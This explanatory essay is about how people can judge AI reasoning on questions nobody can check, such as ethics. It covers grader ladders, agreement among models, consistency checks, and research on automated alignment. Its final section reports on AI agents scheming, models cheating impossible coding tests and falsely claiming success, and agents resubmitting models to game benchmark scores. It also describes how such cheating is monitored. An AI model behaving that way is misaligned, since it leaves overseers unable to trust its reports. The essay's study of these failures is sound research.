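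Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about its authors' reputations and who reviewed it. Often the two kinds of judgment depend on each other. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi because Bob couldn't have invented such a story, but a superintelligent Bob could have. When nobody can judge an AI system's answer directly, people need other evidence about the process behind it.

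### Success on other questions

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using checkable questions to choose a reasoning process. According to *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or policies for reasoning. One system might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another trusted general principles. They might also differ in how strongly they favoured simple theories over ones that fitted the data more closely. Developers would test all the systems on subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the one that did best the uncheckable questions.

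There is some reason to expect good reasoning to transfer from questions people can check to questions they can't. People know many things that nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people didn't evolve to know philosophy, so whatever philosophical knowledge we have probably came from a more general ability to reason. A system that reasons well about physics might likewise reason well about ethics.

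However, a test score can't show which of two explanations is correct if both predict the same score. Suppose developers think their system is equally likely to be truth-seeking or test-fitting. A truth-seeking system tries to work out the answer to every question. A test-fitting system has learned whatever succeeds on questions the developers can mark, and gives answers that merely sound right on the rest. Either would score 95% on the questions the developers can mark.

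By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities of getting that score. The ratio here is 1, so the odds stay even, and a thousand more questions of the same kind would not change them.

The developers can learn more by keeping a whole subject out of training. Suppose a truth-seeking system would be right 95% of the time on the unfamiliar subject, but a test-fitting system only 70% of the time. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand and the system answers 19 of 20 new questions correctly, the odds are now about 55 to 1 that it is truth-seeking. Carlsmith recommends a similar experiment that varies difficulty instead of subject. Researchers who can mark physics problems at levels one and two, but not at level three, could train a system on level one and test it on level two. The result would be some evidence about how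 the system would do on level three.

These experiments can show that a skill transfers from one checkable subject to another. To extend the conclusion to ethics, the developers also need a reason to think that whatever made the system succeed in those subjects also operates in ethics, as the regress argument about track records implies. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it may not. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Physics problems never call for moral intuitions, so two constitutions could get identical scores in physics even if they treat moral intuitions differently, and that difference may be what matters most for ethics.

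In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a related problem about training AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers might want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill transfers. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the system could predict their results perfectly and learn little about honesty.

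Bowkis and colleagues also reject the common argument that AI systems' good writing is evidence that skill at checkable tasks spreads to vaguer ones. Nobody can define good writing precisely, but people can usually recognise it, so developers have been able to train systems directly on human judgments of it. The systems' success at writing therefore doesn't show how they would perform on tasks that people judge badly.

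### Graders who recognise better work

People can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced themselves. Few philosophers can write as well as the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, but many can see how good his work is. Bentham's Bulldog proposes using this ability to improve AI systems in stages. Human philosophers would grade philosophy produced by AI systems, and developers would modify the systems to earn better grades. The improved systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. At each stage, the graders would assess the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

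The ladder works only if each generation can judge the next. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone split the job into small tasks and let the workers hear AI systems debate the issues. Human string theorists might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman research. He thinks people could evaluate AI research much more easily if it were only as good as the best human experts' work.

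Occasional grading failures could also accumulate. Suppose each generation of graders has a 5% chance of rewarding some persuasive mistake that all later generations inherit. After ten generations, the latest system would have about a 40% chance of having inherited at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Training can make such mistakes more common because it rewards whatever reviewers approve of. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. The table shows what they might find in 1,000 arguments from an AI system before and after developers train it to satisfy the reviewers.

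| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 90 | 0 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 82 | 5 |
| Errors they miss | 18 | 45 |

A reader who trusted every argument the reviewers had approved would now accept more than twice as many errors as before. The reviewers would still conclude that the system had improved enormously, because the number of errors they saw would have fallen from 82 to 5.

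Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, makes this kind of objection about philosophy. He thinks training a system to produce plausible philosophy doesn't ensure that the philosophy is true. Commenting on Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he argued that human evaluations don't seem safe when a superhuman system is optimising for them. The system might look competent while lacking important parts of how people do philosophy. He added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree, so a system that imitated human philosophers perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

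A defender of the ladder can answer that philosophers sometimes correct their mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or experience could verify it. Serious philosophers once believed this, and today's philosophers plausibly know it is false. But graders who reward good reasoning may be unable to choose between equally defensible theories. The best Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, might earn the same grade as the best utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might then lead in several directions and never converge on the truth.

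Researchers can at least test ways of grading work on tasks that some humans understand. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge but other people don't. Non-experts could grade the work with help from AI systems, and the researchers could compare their grades with the experts'. A close match would be good evidence that the grading method works on such tasks. Using it on work that no human understands would again require believing that its reliability carries over.

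### Agreement among judges

Another proposal in *Can AI do philosophy?* is to train several different systems and trust them on the subjects where they converge. The mathematics of voting supports this under the right conditions. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

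10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If all five judges always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they give a common answer half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is right about 77% of the time.

Even independent judges help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. On a question that tends to mislead everyone, each judge might be right 40% of the time. The majority of five would be right only 32% of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse. This matters for philosophy because nobody can look up how often the judges are right on a given question.

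AI systems also have many reasons to share errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that different models may have learned from the same data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example of agreement with a common cause. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. When the target was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique from earlier research. The agents had read the same literature survey and could see one another's results, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices would have been.

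On two other problems, agents that shared a starting point still switched to a different technique when it scored better. Agents discussing an ethical question would have no scores to prompt such a switch.

Asking one system the same question repeatedly and averaging its answers reduces random errors, but a mistake that occurs in every run stays in the average. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), averaging ten runs of a forecaster that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a news search improved its Brier score by 6.6%.

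Researchers could measure how often different systems make the same mistakes on checkable questions and prefer combinations that rarely do. Agreement among those systems would then be stronger evidence on questions nobody can check, assuming their errors are no more correlated on those questions. That assumption may be false if the systems learned physics from experiments but ethics from the same few million essays.

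### Consistency without an answer key

Even if nobody knows whether an answer is right, we can sometimes show that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the system must put Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage at 50% or more, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through that stage.

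Checking a system's answers against each other can set a minimum for its errors, as disagreement does for a pair of systems. If a system gives an event a 50% probability and its opposite 70%, at least one forecast must be off by 10 percentage points or more, because the two should add up to 100%.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't affect who is winning (provided neither player can castle), so the program's evaluation shouldn't change, and even a beginner could detect the mistake if it did. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 artificial positions, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Letting it examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor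 of between 3 and 6.6. A search designed to find failures found as many as nine times more large ones than random sampling did.

The language models of 2023 were far less consistent when they made forecasts. Fluri and colleagues scored each violation of consistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. They also tried telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. The table shows how often strong violations occurred.

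| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction nearly eliminated strong violations of the rule it was meant for, but violations of the other two rules increased. Those increases could be due to chance, because the two checks used only 104 and 51 sets of questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also reports mixed results from a later experiment, in which training a small forecasting model cut its average violation by 75% for a rule about two events both happening, but raised it by 46% for the rule about opposites.

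Consistency checks can also test decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then made some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. These reversals show that the model is using a bad rule, even if nobody knows the right decision in any of the cases.

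Passing the checks is harder to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple measures of consistency. This would be encouraging if consistent forecasters were also accurate, which *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) investigated.

One of their measures of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, as in a Dutch book argument. Among the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones generally had better Brier scores. The correlation for all the checks combined ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the set of questions and the measure of inconsistency. A check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlation, up to 0.92. The correlation for the check on opposites ranged from −0.36 to 0.67.

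Consistency and accuracy may be correlated partly because better models have more of both, in which case making a model more consistent needn't make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a forecaster's answers to related questions until they fitted together better. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. The researchers also point out that a forecaster who answers "50%" to every question passes several of the consistency checks.

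Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of improving their forecaster on questions whose answers became known later. Negative numbers in the table are improvements, and the last column covers sets of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −41.5% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
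| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Use a model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86.1% |

The third method removed every inconsistency that they measured and still made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some inconsistency behind.

Consistency alone does little to make forecasts accurate. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 70% chance of not happening, the nearest consistent forecasts are 40% and 60%. This adjustment is certain to help slightly, since it lowers the sum of the two Brier penalties from 0.74 to 0.72 if the event happens and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it doesn't. But forecasts of 10% and 90% are also consistent, and their penalties add up to 1.62 if the event happens.

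Yuan and colleagues had more success because their trained model also read the forecaster's reasoning. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. An inconsistency seems most useful as a sign that the reasoning needs rechecking. Their model was also trained on earlier forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody can provide such training data for ethics.

Consistent answers may be evidence of what a model's view is. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) measures whether a model gives the same answer in different contexts, to estimate whether the answer follows from the model's own picture of the world. This can expose an answer that depends on how someone asked, but it can't show that the model's picture is accurate.

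If the truths about a subject all fit together, an AI that knows most of them can often infer the rest. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz questions whether normative truths (truths about what is good or what people ought to do) fit together in this way. Values may conflict. Suppose a woman misses her friend's wedding, which she had promised to attend, because she stopped to help an injured stranger. She may have done the right thing and still owe her friend an apology. An AI that tried to remove every conflict might wrongly conclude that the promise no longer counted for anything.

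One can say without contradiction that the promise and the stranger both mattered, and rank either one higher. Coherence therefore leaves open how much each consideration counts, which is usually what people want to know when they ask for advice about such a choice.

### Whose philosophy?

Carlsmith describes philosophy as partly a way of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases. Most people can tell honest advice from brainwashing, for example, but it is less clear when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulation. A highly capable AI system would face much harder cases. It might foresee that people's answer to a question would depend on how it phrased the question. It couldn't settle which phrasing was manipulative just by asking them, because it would have to choose a phrasing for that question too.

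Carlsmith suggests that some of these questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. People might still care about extending their concepts in one particular way because it is theirs. Alien species might agree with us about how to predict whether a new technology is safe, yet extend their moral concepts quite differently. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He expects advanced systems to be capable of this eventually, and worries more about whether they will do it.

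If he is right, reliability again depends on the evaluator's goals, this time through the choice of a standard. An evaluator who counts an answer as correct when people would endorse it on reflection has to decide which people. Suppose Ana and Ben would, on reflection, give opposite verdicts on 20 of 100 moral dilemmas. A system that always gives Ana's verdict is right 100% of the time by her standard and 80% of the time by Ben's. As a defender of goal-independence can point out, both figures are facts once somebody has chosen the standard. But choosing between the standards means taking a side on the 20 dilemmas, which the system was supposed to help with.

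Wei Dai thinks developers face an unattractive choice between imposing their own philosophical tradition on the rest of humanity and trying to make AI systems reproduce the whole range of human traditions or some compromise between them. Carlsmith compares this problem to the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow, and doesn't try to settle either question.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that moral truths would be easier for AI to discover if they consisted of facts about what people would care about in other circumstances, because such facts are verifiable. For example, researchers could ask an AI system to predict what a group of people would think about a dilemma after a month of discussion, and then hold the discussion. This would only test predictions about how people reflect in practice, with limited time and knowledge, and the organisers' choice of arguments could influence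 the result. The test also wouldn't help with questions such as whether God exists, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Convincing assessments of safety

Whether a future AI system will try to deceive its developers is a factual question, but testing it directly could be disastrous. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. Each generation of agents would help estimate the probability that the next one is "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The researchers argue that the estimate could be convincing but catastrophically wrong even if no agent sabotages the research.

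When nobody can check a new AI system's conclusion, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must judge how much this evidence shows about the new system, and human judgment on such questions may be systematically flawed. If so, agents that learn from those judgments would inherit the flaws.

The other reason is that researchers may combine sound results badly. Suppose ten studies have each found no sign of scheming, and each had a 30% chance of missing it in a system that is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about six in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being false, and every study would miss the scheming if the theory were false. Then the chance that all ten would miss it is at least 10%, even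 if researchers carried out every study correctly.

Checking studies in pairs can miss connections among them. If someone tosses two fair coins, the first result doesn't tell you the second, or whether the two match, but any two of these three facts determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of research papers can be connected in this way even when no two of them seem to be.

Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Later evidence corrects many scientific errors, but with a dangerous AI system the correction might come only after its release.

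Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to notice than human ones. Agents may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, produce more research than people can read carefully, or use arguments that nobody can follow. Current models already misreport their work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The claim that future errors will be harder to catch rests on a plausible argument rather than on measurements.

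Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied automated research whose results they could measure. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. The agents proposed training methods and applied each one to a small model for about half an hour. Separate software then scored the result on several benchmarks. For all ten problems, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents tried to improve their score on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

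The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Some agents tried to exploit this by submitting the same model again in the hope of a higher score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the monitoring system caught among 1,601 methods.

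Chen and colleagues say their work differs from the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is only partly right, since language models graded some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and scored another set of test conversations. Their check for damage to other abilities was also imprecise. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, but the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Other researchers can still repeat these measurements, add benchmarks and find out whether the results hold.

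The same study includes something like one rung of the ladder of graders. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's score on a test of its behaviour had reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. A weaker system can therefore measurably improve a stronger one. But Sonnet had used the same type of test to choose its training data, so the score is weaker evidence about behaviour the test doesn't measure.

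Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to judge, so the two papers are compatible. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would address their own worry more directly. One team would tell an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with the help of other agents. Because the first team would know where the errors were, it could count how many the second team missed. The count would cover only planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than those an agent makes unintentionally.
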